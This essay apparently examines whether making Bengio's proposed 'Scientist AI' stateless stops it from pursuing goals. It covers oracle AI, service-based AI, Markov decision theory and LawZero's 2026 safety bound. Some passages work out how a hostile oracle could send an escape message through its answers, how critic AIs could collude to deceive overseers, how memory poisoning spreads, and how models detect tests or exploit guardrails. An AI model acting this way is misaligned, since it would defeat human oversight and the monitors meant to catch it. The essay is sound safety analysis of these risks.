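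Line 4 is true by definition. The conclusion follows only if "persistent" means the same thing in lines 2 and 4, and it may not. Line 4 rules out only information that earlier calls stored. A goal that lasts for one long call, or one that training left in the weights, could also count as persistent.

An agent that accumulates observations across queries can learn who its users are, what they check and when a test has ended. If it has a bad goal, it could use this record to choose when to act on it. A stateless system with the same goal is less able to do this, unless the query supplies the missing facts. Persistent state can also hide a goal, though how well depends on its form, since a reviewer can read a text file more easily than an array of numbers.

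### The three pillars

Building on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, Bengio and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the "pillars of agency". A system can have more or less of each pillar.

*Affordances* are the actions open to a system. In examples from Fornasiere and colleagues, a weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues put a person with locked-in syndrome at the bottom of the range, because that person may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

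*Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, other things being equal, and to favor behavior that brings it about. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the standard way does not, but one trained to give double weight to one of its classes does. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction p of cases like the present one are "yes", and the classifier reports a probability q. Standard training minimises

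−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = p, so the best the classifier can do is report the true fraction. Doubling the weight on "yes" doubles the first term, and the minimum moves to q = 2p/(1 + p). If half the cases are "yes", the classifier now reports 0.67. It leans toward "yes" on every call with no memory at all, because the lean is in its weights.

*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, reasoning and memory. Memory therefore falls under two pillars, goal-directedness when it holds a goal and intelligence when it helps a system reason, so a rule against persistent state limits both.

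In the online discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a commenter who defended the general approach suggested a way to tell a worrying agent from an oracle, a system that only answers questions. An agent selects its outputs to cause a certain outcome, so they change when people change how they respond, while an oracle's outputs depend on something like truth, however people respond. Suppose the evidence gives a compound an 85% chance of dissolving, and a chemist will make it if the answer is above 0.8. An oracle answers 0.85, and the chemist makes the compound. If the chemist raises the threshold to 0.9, the oracle still answers 0.85, and the chemist doesn't make it. An agent selecting its answers to get the compound made would answer 0.95 if it knew about the new threshold.

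### Why restrict two pillars

If loss of control needs all three pillars, removing one should be enough to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless restrict both affordances and goal-directedness, partly as insurance, since agency comes in degrees and a measure meant to remove a pillar may only weaken it. They don't restrict intelligence because it makes the system useful, though they accept that a narrow system, trained for one task such as driving, might be safe enough because it lacks general ability.

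A toy calculation illustrates the benefit of cutting more than one pillar. If each of the three pillars is scored from 1 to 10 and danger grows with the product of the scores, a system with 8 on every pillar scores 512. Cutting goal-directedness to 2 lowers the product to 128, and cutting affordances to 2 as well lowers it to 32. Nobody has measured such scores, and danger may not multiply so neatly, but in this model a partial cut to one pillar still leaves considerable danger.

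The Scientist AI's affordances are limited because its only "action" is to return a probability, and a fully trained system would have one correct probability for each query. How limited they stay depends on the user. Another commenter pointed out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a player once someone uses its grades to choose moves, even though the program hasn't changed. The commenter also argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, and that errors in the system's model of the world could produce something equivalent to a persistent goal.

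LawZero has since softened its claim about the pillars. In 2025, it wrote that eliminating any one of them was "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". In the later overview, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that removing one "substantially reduces the associated risks", which fits better with pillars that can be present to different degrees.

The overview also bases its argument more on training than on memory. It starts with a network with random weights, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, because pursuing one in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. If serving some goal took the right option in each of 20 two-way choices, random choices would manage it about once in a million tries. The overview proposes to keep training from introducing a goal by withholding any signal about the effects of the system's answers. If that works, the system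 won't be goal-directed, whether or not it has a memory. Statelessness then becomes a second safeguard, which is probably the right role for it given the doubt about line 2.

### Oracles with a reset button

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design resembles earlier proposals for oracles. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and with AIs that act on goals of their own.

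An oracle in this sense can have a memory, because the definition limits only what the system does. It could spend a year answering the same five people and learn which arguments persuade each of them. Resetting the oracle, which the 2012 paper also discusses, is an extra precaution against a system that may already have bad goals. Bengio and colleagues expect the lack of a persistent state to also help prevent such goals from developing.

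The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a particularly strict version in which the oracle answers only yes or no and the operators reset it after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asked whether a hostile system could still smuggle out a dangerous message, perhaps one that would help it escape. He concluded that this may be possible in principle, but that whether it would work in practice was unclear and depended on how well the system could hide that its answers were dishonest.

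An oracle that sends a message through its yes/no answers needs its lies to go unnoticed. Each answer carries at most one bit, so a message of 100 characters at 7 bits each takes 700 answers. If the honest answer happens to match the required bit half the time, the oracle has to lie about 350 times. If the operators already know the truth for a random 1% of their questions, and the oracle can't tell which, the chance that they catch none of the lies is 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 3%. The reset also makes sending the message harder, because the oracle doesn't know whether it is on bit 5 or bit 605 and would have to work that out from the question. An oracle would be much more likely to avoid detection if it lied only where nobody could check, or if its message fitted into a few bits.

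### AI as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent that persists between tasks. It could be a collection of services, each of which performs a limited task and stops. The usual example is machine translation. A translator may need to know a great deal about sport, law and chemistry to turn one piece of text into another, but besides that knowledge it needs only the sentence it is translating.

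Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns subgoals that help with almost any long-term aim, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and protecting the aim from change. Drexler replies that these subgoals are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with an hour to design a bracket gains nothing from surviving until next year, and trying to survive would waste part of its hour.

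Memory is less central to Drexler's account than to Bengio's. Drexler notes that software, unlike animals, doesn't need to exist continuously and can start on demand. He mentions memory explicitly when discussing the risk that AI systems meant to check one another might collude to deceive people. He recommends using fixed, "hence memory-free", copies on many separate problems, so that each makes a single decision without information about the past.

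Limiting a system's task is different from making it stateless. A service that keeps notes for a week while planning a conference and then stops for good has a bounded task, but it carries information between calls. A stateless system could in principle still favor the same distant outcome on every call, so its goals would not be bounded. Drexler relies mainly on task limits for safety, and warns that people could combine services into a full agent or that agent-like behavior could emerge unintentionally.

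Supporters of Bengio's rule can thus draw on earlier ideas to claim three separate benefits of forgetting: a system cannot carry a plan or a grudge from one query to the next, its behavior in tests predicts its behavior in real use, and the damage from a bad input ends with that query. The evidence for each is different, and a system can have one benefit without the others.

### Nowhere to keep a plan or a grudge

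Persistent state could let a model act on a grudge. Suppose a user threatens on Monday to replace the model, and on Tuesday asks it to check some code. A model with memory could treat the user worse because of the threat. The threat can't affect a stateless model's response, however intelligent the model is, because it came after training and is in neither the weights nor Tuesday's query. This protection fails only if someone includes Monday's conversation in Tuesday's query or in the training data for a later version.

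Bargains over time fail for a similar reason. Imagine that one AI system proposes designs and a second looks for flaws. The critic gets 1 point for reporting a flaw. If it stays silent, it gets nothing in that round, but the proposer rewards it with 0.4 points in each of the next ten rounds. If both systems remember earlier rounds, they collude, because silence brings the critic 4 points instead of 1. If the proposer forgets after every round, it can't reward past silence, so the critic does better by reporting the flaw. This is why repeated dealings with visible actions appear on Drexler's list of conditions that help collusion.

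Statelessness prevents AI systems from colluding through an exchange of favors, but Drexler notes that systems that reason alike might collude without one, each expecting the others to reach the same conclusion. His answer is to give the systems different knowledge and opposing roles, so that each would correctly judge collusion to be risky.

Plans are harder to rule out than grudges, because a plan need not depend on any past event. A stateless system can't record that it has finished step 3 and should begin step 4. But if the query reveals how far the plan has progressed, the system may be able to work out the next step, just as a chess engine can find a good move from the current position without knowing the earlier moves. Statelessness therefore gives strong protection against behavior that requires information from earlier queries, but weaker protection against behavior the model can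 work out from the current one.

### Tests that carry over

An agent with a memory may pass a test in March and fail the same test in June because of what it stored in between. A stateless model's test results stay valid until someone changes the weights or the serving software.

When a model's answers vary at random, the probability of a harmful answer to a given query is the same in testing and in use, so one good answer proves little. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain query once in a thousand tries, a single test will miss it 99.9% of the time. If users then send the query 10,000 times, they will get about ten harmful answers. Making the system deterministic solves this for any query the developer has tested.

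A developer can test only a tiny fraction of the queries a model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible queries of 100 tokens, most of them gibberish, and a developer might test a million. For the rest, the developer has to generalise from a sample. If 10,000 queries drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. For a service that handles a million queries a day, that still allows up to 300 failures daily.

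Even that figure holds only if deployed queries resemble the tested ones, because statelessness guarantees the same behavior only for the same query. Suppose 1% of deployed queries are of a new kind, perhaps because users have started to attach laboratory videos. The tests don't show how often the model fails on these, so there could be another 10,000 failures a day.

The difference between test queries and real ones matters most if a model can recognise a test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Bengio said that the most advanced systems now know when people are testing them and behave differently to pass. Forgetting earlier calls does not prevent this, since an artificial scenario or an odd date in the query may reveal that it is a test.

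Statelessness makes a better test possible. A developer can record real queries, with users' permission, and rerun them unchanged. A stateless model cannot tell the rerun from the original, because everything that may affect its answer is identical. Replaying an agent's call also requires its stored state, and anything missing from that state could reveal that the call is a replay. Replay finds problems only after the fact, because it covers only queries that people have already sent, but it removes one way for a model to behave well only when observed.

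### Damage that ends with the call

Persistent state can let one malicious input affect many later answers. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling AI systems to recommend a certain supplier, and an assistant reads the page while answering one of its 1,000 daily queries. If the assistant is stateless, the page affects one answer. If it saves "prefer this supplier" in a memory that it reads on every query, and nobody notices for 30 days, the page can affect 30,000 answers. Experiments on agents with memory have produced attacks of this kind.

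The benefit shrinks if the assistant keeps encountering the same input. The page is still on the web, and if 5% of queries lead the assistant to it, the stateless version gives 50 affected answers a day. Deleting the page or blocking it in the search tool fixes the problem completely for the stateless version, but the operator of the assistant with persistent state must also find and delete the note.

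A call's effect on a stateless model ends with the call, but any email the assistant sent stays sent and any file it deleted stays deleted. Limits on affordances protect against that kind of damage. A Predictor that can only return a number does less harm in one bad call than an assistant with access to a bank account, although neither carries any information into the next call.

Statelessness also helps an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt to trick the model has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A human clerk would grow suspicious long before the 500th attempt. A stateless model treats that attempt exactly as it treated the first, so the operator has to count attempts in the surrounding software, which then needs its own memory.

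### One task, two designs

All three benefits can be seen by giving the same job to an agent with a goal file and to a stateless Predictor. The chemist wants to replace an expensive solvent with a cheaper one and has three candidates, A, B and C. The agent reads its file before each step and updates it afterwards. The Predictor returns the probability that a given solvent will work. The numbers are invented.

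| Event | Agent with a goal file | Chemist with a stateless Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The job begins | The chemist writes "find a cheaper solvent and order a sample" in the file | The chemist writes the same aim in a notebook |
| Comparing candidates | The agent ranks A first and B second, and adds "next: check suppliers" | Three separate queries return 0.85 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.10 for C |
| A supplier's page falsely calls A unstable | The agent reads the page and adds "rule out A" | The chemist attaches the page to a query about A, and the estimate falls to 0.40 |
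| The next call, without the page | The agent reads "rule out A" and orders B | The estimate for A is 0.85 again |
| The chemist drops the project | The agent carries on until someone edits the file or stops it | No more queries arrive, and nothing happens |

When the Predictor's output goes from 0.40 back to 0.85, the chemist can infer that the page alone caused the drop, and so has a reason to check the page. The agent's file contains the conclusion without the evidence, so the agent has no particular reason to doubt it in a later call. A better agent would record its sources, and a careless chemist using the Predictor might also copy "0.40" into the notebook and order B.

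Both columns contain a persistent goal state. In one it is a file that the agent reads and rewrites, and in the other it is the chemist's notebook and intentions. The stateless design leaves the goal with a person, who can reconsider it and who has to be there for the work to continue.

The same model could serve in both columns, since the agent's persistence comes from the file and from the program that keeps calling the model. If that program replaced the chemist, queried the Predictor for the action that would best advance the goal, carried it out and fed back the result, the system in the right-hand column would become the agent in the left. The 2025 rule is meant to prevent this conversion, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could cause it unintentionally.

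LawZero now plans to build an agent from the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the emphasis on a non-agentic system "could have been better" communicated, and that the agent is the next step after building a guardrail. For each possible action, the system would estimate how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio expects the agent to be safe because the Predictor answers honestly and can estimate how reliable its answers are, so the system can reject questions on which it is unreliable. Even with a stateless Predictor, the system as a whole would not be stateless, because the agent would still have a goal to pursue from one step to the next.

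## Whether a system without memory can pursue a goal

The argument for statelessness depends on the premise that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state. Bengio and colleagues (2025) derive this premise from their definition of goal-directedness. They argue that a system with a goal has made an arbitrary choice about what to value, so it needs "a persistent state to keep track of that choice".

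### A game table that never loses

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking one of nine squares, and the first to get three marks in a row wins. The player who goes first, using crosses, can face 2,423 different positions. A table that lists one move for each position is enough to play a full game, because choosing a move only requires looking up the current board.

A programmer can fill in the table by working backwards. Finished boards score 1 if crosses won, 0 for a draw and −1 if crosses lost. An unfinished board with one empty square gets the score of the finished board that follows it. When an unfinished board has two empty squares, it is noughts' turn, so the board gets the lower of the two scores that could follow. The programmer continues back to the empty board, using the highest score that could follow on crosses' turns and the lowest on noughts' turns, then records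 the best move for each of the 2,423 positions and discards the scores.

A lookup table can play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, and it carries nothing from one turn to the next. Replacing the table with an identical copy after each move would not change the game, because the marks on the board provide all the history needed to choose the next move.

A table that lists a move for each position in a game has no memory, but it can still pursue a goal, because its moves can all aim at winning. If the programmer reverses the scoring used to choose those moves, the new table covers the same positions, also without memory, but its moves aim at losing.

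In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system's behavior shows intention when it reliably produces an outcome that behavior without an aim would almost never reach. The table meets this test because it gets through 100 games unbeaten every time. When both players move at random, the one who goes first avoids defeat in about 71% of games, so the chance of that player getting through 100 games unbeaten is less than one in 500 trillion.

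A goal can persist throughout a game simply because it is written on a page that nobody changes during play. A trained model's weights also stay fixed between calls, so a rule against memory between calls does not remove any goal in them.

### When a memoryless rule is the best possible

The result for noughts and crosses is an instance of a general theorem about *Markov decision processes*. Such a process has finite lists of situations and actions. The theory calls the situations "states", though they belong to the outside world and not to the decision-maker. Taking action a in situation s brings an expected payoff R(s, a) and leads to each next situation s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Neither the payoff nor the probability depends on how s came about.

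The decision-maker sees the situation at every step and wants the largest expected total payoff. A payoff that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a fixed number below 1, so later payoffs count for less.

For every problem of this kind, there is a fixed table with one action per situation that does at least as well as any other strategy, including those that remember everything. To see why, let V(s) be the best total anyone can expect from situation s onwards. Then

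V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all the next situations. Everything in the brackets depends only on s and a. The best action in s is therefore the same however the decision-maker got there, and remembering the route can't improve on it.

A memoryless table can also carry out a plan with many steps. Suppose a robot in a corridor of five squares gets a payoff of 1 for stepping onto the fifth, and γ is 0.9. The highest discounted totals it can get from squares 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. On square 3, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the table lists "right" for that square. The same comparison gives "right" for squares 1, 2 and 4. Starting from square 1, the robot completes a four-step plan without counting its steps, because its position shows how many are left.

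The theorem requires the decision-maker to see everything relevant, including the time left if there is a deadline. The more complete the queries are, the less a stateless model is limited by its lack of memory. A one-line question falls far short of the theorem's condition, but including the chemist's whole lab notebook in every query may come close.

### When memory matters

Memory helps when two situations look the same but need different actions. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much the lack of it can cost, using an example that works like a machine with two buttons and two hidden settings. In each setting, one button pays R and flips the machine to the other setting, where the other button is the right one. Pressing the wrong button costs R and leaves the setting unchanged. The player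 can't see the setting. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Strategy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Seeing the setting and pressing the right button | 10 |
| Alternating between the buttons, after a wrong start | 8 |
| Pressing a button at random each time | 0 |
| Always pressing the same button, after a right start | −8 |

All the gaps grow in proportion to R, so hiding a single fact can cost any amount.

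Only the last two strategies are memoryless, and the random one is better. Bengio's 2025 rule that identical calls must give identical results would exclude the random strategy and leave only the worst one. Alternating normally takes one bit of memory, to record the last button pressed. But if each query carries a serial number, a stateless model can press one button on odd numbers and the other on even ones, and do nearly as well as a player who sees everything.

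A maze shows the same problem more simply. A sign at the entrance points left or right, with equal probability. The walker then follows a corridor to a junction that always looks the same, and scores 1 for turning the way the sign pointed and 0 otherwise. A walker with memory averages 1.0. A walker without memory turns left with some fixed probability p, whatever the sign showed, and averages

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5.

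No choice of p does better. But a walker with a piece of chalk can follow fixed rules. It starts a chalk line if the sign points left, extends the line in the corridor if there is one, and at the junction turns left if there is a line and right if there isn't. Each rule uses only what the walker can see at that moment, and the average is 1.0 again.

### Learning to leave marks

A person wrote the rules in the maze example, but *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) tested whether a memoryless system can learn to leave useful marks by itself. The paper borrows the biological term *stigmergy*, which describes how the results of an insect's activity prompt further activity. One everyday example it gives is leaving a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work.

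In one study, a learning program had some bits of storage outside itself. It saw the bits along with each observation, and its actions included setting and clearing them. With enough bits, the best memoryless rule for the program makes the program and bits together behave as well as possible.

In one test, a cart had to travel along a line of five locations, pick up a load at one end and deliver it to the other. The cart couldn't see whether it was loaded, so the places in between looked the same in both directions. One bit of memory is enough to tell the cart which way to go. The cart sets the bit at the unloading end, drives toward the load while the bit is set, then clears it on arrival and drives back. The researchers ran each of two learning methods 50 times, with 1,000 trials per run. In most runs, both methods settled on the shortest possible trip.

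The researchers then added a second loading place, where picking up a load brought a punishment. Only one of the two methods still came close to the best possible trip, so training may not find a good memoryless rule even when one exists. According to Peshkin and colleagues, earlier work had proved that finding the best memoryless rule is computationally hard in general.

Training put the cart's goal of delivering loads into its program's table of actions, while its one bit of memory records only how far the current delivery has got. Without the bit, the cart would still have the goal but not the information it needs to choose a direction. Resetting a model between calls similarly removes its record of progress but not its goal. Real models also leave marks in files and on web pages, from which they may recover that record.

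### Separate calls with the same weights

If a goal is in the weights, every call has it, and calls can work toward it together without exchanging information. Suppose two calls get the same query, and each must answer "left" or "right". A deterministic stateless model gives the same answer both times, so it always succeeds if the answers must match and always fails if they must differ. Tossing a coin for each answer would succeed half the time when the answers must differ. Shared weights therefore make agreement easy, but dividing up a task requires queries that differ, for example in their serial numbers.

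Every call to a stateless model can follow a rule stored in the weights during training, but calls cannot share a decision made after training. For example, a model could learn in training to give bad advice on any query dated after a certain day, and every call would then follow that rule.

Shared weights also change the arithmetic of errors. Suppose a chemist plans a reaction and asks five separate questions about its dangers, and the model wrongly answers "safe" 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are wrong is

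0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or once in ten billion cases. But all five answers come from the same weights, so one gap in what the model learned can spoil them all. Suppose one reaction in 1,000 involves a type of compound that the model always misjudges, and the other errors are independent. The overall error rate can still be 1%, with nine-tenths of the errors independent, but all five answers are now wrong about once in 1,000 cases. That is ten million times as often.

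A model can make these errors without pursuing a goal. Five wrong answers are equally dangerous to the chemist whether they come from a gap in the training data or a hidden aim, and statelessness doesn't prevent them in either case.

Errors that repeat are also easier to exploit. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much more capable than the guardrail checking it can find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that searches 100,000 of them will find about ten. A deterministic stateless guardrail will pass those ten every time in the same context.

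### The 2025 reply: one right answer

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also argue that, apart from its lack of memory, the Scientist AI has no room to pursue a goal because each query has only one correct probability. A chatbot can choose among thousands of good answers and could favor those that serve some aim, but a Predictor has no such choice when the correct answer is 0.85.

Bengio and colleagues identify two exceptions, the first of which is a query with an impossible premise. The probability of y given x is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is 0/0, and training doesn't favor any answer over another. This would happen if a chemist asked how a compound behaves in a beaker that is both full and empty. They propose rejecting queries with contradictory or extremely improbable premises.

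The second exception is a prediction that affects what it predicts. Suppose forecasting a 90% chance of a bank's failure would scare enough customers to make 90% correct, while a forecast of 10% would calm them and make 10% correct. A model that picks one of these forecasts is also choosing how likely the bank is to fail. The remedy proposed in 2025 was to ask the model about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it at once. One critic objected that this makes the forecasts less accurate for the real world, where people read them. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can estimate the effects of releasing each answer, and the scaffold chooses between self-consistent answers using explicit rules that people can audit.

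Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network only approximates the correct answer, even when there is only one. The chemist might get 0.83 or 0.88 instead of 0.85, and a model could in principle promote an outcome through small errors that are all biased in the same direction. So the reply also needs a reason to expect that the errors don't form such a pattern.

### The 2025 reply: a penalty on hidden agendas

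Their reason in 2025 was a preference for short theories. The Scientist AI is meant to weigh theories by Bayes' rule, which multiplies a theory's *prior* probability, assigned before seeing the data, by the probability that the theory gives to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's description. If a hidden agenda adds 10 bits to a theory, its prior falls by a factor of

2¹⁰ = 1,024.

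An elaborate agenda would need many more bits. At 100, the factor is about 10³⁰.

Bengio and colleagues expect a second penalty because computing power is limited. A network that uses capacity to compute a secret plan has less left for predicting the data, so some of its predictions get worse.

The first penalty is easy to overcome if the extra bits help to explain the data. If a theory's 10 additional bits let it assign 0.7% more probability to each of 1,000 observations, it gains a factor of 1.007¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1,070, which more than makes up for its length. An agenda that explains nothing has no such gain to offset the penalty. But much of the data describes people who plan and deceive, so a good theory has to model how they do it. Adapting that model to another purpose might take only a few more bits.

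The penalty also applies to theories, but the answers come from a network trained to approximate the right weighting of those theories. The prior doesn't guarantee that the network's errors won't serve a goal. Bengio and colleagues write that more research is needed to understand this threat.

### Training that ignores consequences

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues focus on how a goal could get into the weights. They require *consequence-invariant training*, in which no training signal depends on how the model's deployed answers affect the world.

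One way to train a network to play noughts and crosses is to let it play and reinforce the moves that led to wins, which directly selects for moves that bring about a win. Another way is to give it a fixed archive of old games and train it to estimate how often crosses win from each position. Because the archive is fixed, what people do with the estimates doesn't affect the training, so the network isn't rewarded for making crosses win.

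The requirement covers the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions of the model. A developer who released ten versions and kept the one whose users got the best results would break the requirement, even if each version had learned only from a fixed archive, because the developer would be selecting for effects on users. The Predictor may still learn to predict the consequences of its answers.

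The paper also defines the property mathematically, using possible futures that are equally likely in advance. If someone relabels such futures by swapping them around, training should proceed exactly as before, with the labels swapped. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right along a line at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts affect its chance of moving right. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of a move to the right from position z, minus one half. Swapping left and right produces an equally likely set of futures, so a Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must satisfy

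b(−z) = −b(z).

At z = 0, this gives b(0) = 0. A Predictor that steered the point to position 5 would have to push it right from 0, so the condition rules out such a Predictor.

The requirement doesn't rule out steering the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on symmetry, and most real outcomes that people worry about have no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement only to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They call the requirement strong and hard to verify from a system's behavior. How the formal definition relates to the plain-language rule is still an open question.

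### The 2026 bound

Without a reward for consequences, training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the risk of the event too much. A Predictor is *dangerous* if, despite the guardrail, its answers raise the log-odds of the event by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). With A_safe = 0.69, the answers can roughly double a one-in-a-million risk without the Predictor counting as dangerous.

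The theorem then groups Predictors into *loss bands*. Predictors in the same band have about the same training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian ones. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the fraction of dangerous Predictors, in any band and at any step.

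Suppose that at most one in a billion untrained Predictors in any band is dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most C_bad = 1,000. Then at most one in a million trained Predictors in each band is dangerous, so the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is also at most one in a million, whichever band training ends in. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed.

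A table that never loses at noughts and crosses shows why both factors matter. Such tables are extremely rare among random tables, but training on wins can make getting one almost certain, so the equivalent of C_bad for that kind of training is enormous. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small for the Scientist AI because consequence-invariant training has no direct signal pointing to the dangerous Predictors.

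Statelessness appears in neither factor. The paper mentions it in one sentence, as "a further mitigation" against strategies that need persistent state across queries. Every Predictor in the theorem is stateless by definition, so the theorem assumes that a stateless system can cause coordinated harm over many calls. Otherwise there would be no dangerous Predictors to count and no need for the bound. The game table shows that a system can coordinate its outputs across calls without memory.

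### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

To suggest how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues consider a Predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 harmful replies to each, all of which the guardrail would have to pass. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make them all is

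0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the chemist's five questions show how misleading such a figure can be. The paper's guardrail compares the risk of releasing a reply with the risk of withholding it. A Predictor that always gave the same estimate for both would find no added risk and pass all 10,000 replies. This requires only one simple fault rather than 10,000 coordinated ones, and it would leave users unprotected if the chatbot was harmful.

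A Predictor with such a fault would probably have a high training loss, so training should move away from it. But R_shell is the worst fraction in any band, including those with high loss. An appendix gives a more precise bound that weights each band by how likely training is to be in it. For each band, it has the form

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

K measures how much training can accidentally favor dangerous Predictors, and K₀ measures how much the random starting point can. N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. dΨ measures how rare those patterns are, and should be large because d is roughly the number of possible queries. If the first three terms add up to 50, the bound is e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, when dΨ is 80, and 1 when dΨ is 50.

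Bengio and colleagues point out that dΨ could collapse if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss, which could happen with questions that rarely come up in training. They suggest giving safety questions substantial weight during training so that errors on them would affect the loss more.

### What remains unproved

Nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell for a realistic system. One proposal is to search for dangerous Predictors across many random starting points and training runs. Finding many in one loss band would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them.

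The theorem also defines danger by the Bayesian posterior, the best estimate from the training data, rather than by what would actually happen. A hazard that the data don't reveal is missing from both the Predictor's target and the definition of "dangerous".

Even a perfect Predictor might not be safe enough behind the guardrail, since small risks can add up. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.001, below a guardrail limit of 0.01, and the effects add, 10,000 answers raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the perfect Predictor over a whole deployment as a separate assumption that developers must check. Under that assumption, they also show that as computation grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the correct answers and the system becomes as safe as the ideal one. This simpler fallback result doesn't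 need C_bad, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a Predictor with limited training.

A stateless model could still have a goal hidden in its weights. The paper describes such an "inner optimizer", which gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It argues that the optimizer would either show up in its explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises and the bound covers. This argument is a reason to think a hidden goal is unlikely, but its strength depends on the same unmeasured quantities.

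LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system under the stated conditions as "extremely small". It calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

### Is the Scientist AI really without goals?

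Fornasiere and colleagues aim for a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". "Incapable" is too strong if it refers to the network's design, because a network flexible enough to predict the world could also learn the noughts-and-crosses table, or a much more dangerous one. At most, consequence-invariant training makes the network unlikely to learn such a table.

One online critic of the 2025 paper argued that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, even without a memory. Another noted that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might return a plan that includes building an AI agent. Such a plan could be dangerous even if the predictor has no goal, because someone may follow it.

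A commenter who defended the general approach said agency is more likely when training rewards outcomes over long periods, with fast feedback from the world. By this standard, a stock-trading system trained on years of profits is much more likely to be an agent than the Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed dataset. This seems the most convincing version of the claim that the Scientist AI is not an agent, and it doesn't depend on whether the system has memory.

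Another commenter pointed out an opposing effect. If training without rewards for outcomes is less efficient, a developer who needs a certain level of ability will have to use more computation, which could itself make agency more likely. The commenter thought it might take experiments to find out which effect is larger.

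## How information returns through queries, outputs and retraining

The function f(x) = x + 1 has no memory. Given 4, it returns 5, regardless of earlier inputs. But a short program can use it to count 1, 2, 3 and so on by starting at 0 and passing each result back in as the next input.

An engineer can build any machine with state from a stateless component and a loop. The component takes the old state as part of its input and returns the new state as part of its output, which the loop carries back for the next step. Computer chips work like this, with logic gates that store nothing and registers that hold the results until the next tick of the clock. So even if a model is proven stateless, the systems people build around it may still carry information from one query to the next.

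By design, the test for statelessness doesn't detect such loops. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" at random, someone pastes the answer into a second query, and the model repeats it. A person who sees only the second answer learns the first one from it, which is 1 bit of information, but a person who has already read the second query learns nothing more about the first answer. Leakage is measured with the query taken as given, so it is zero here even though information passed from the first query to the second.

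### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

As in the solvent example, a program can turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would serve a goal and carrying out the answers. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that including new observations in each query would also give the agent situational awareness. They say the same method works with a language model not trained to follow instructions. The program states the goal in the text at every step, and the model continues the text as a person with that goal plausibly would.

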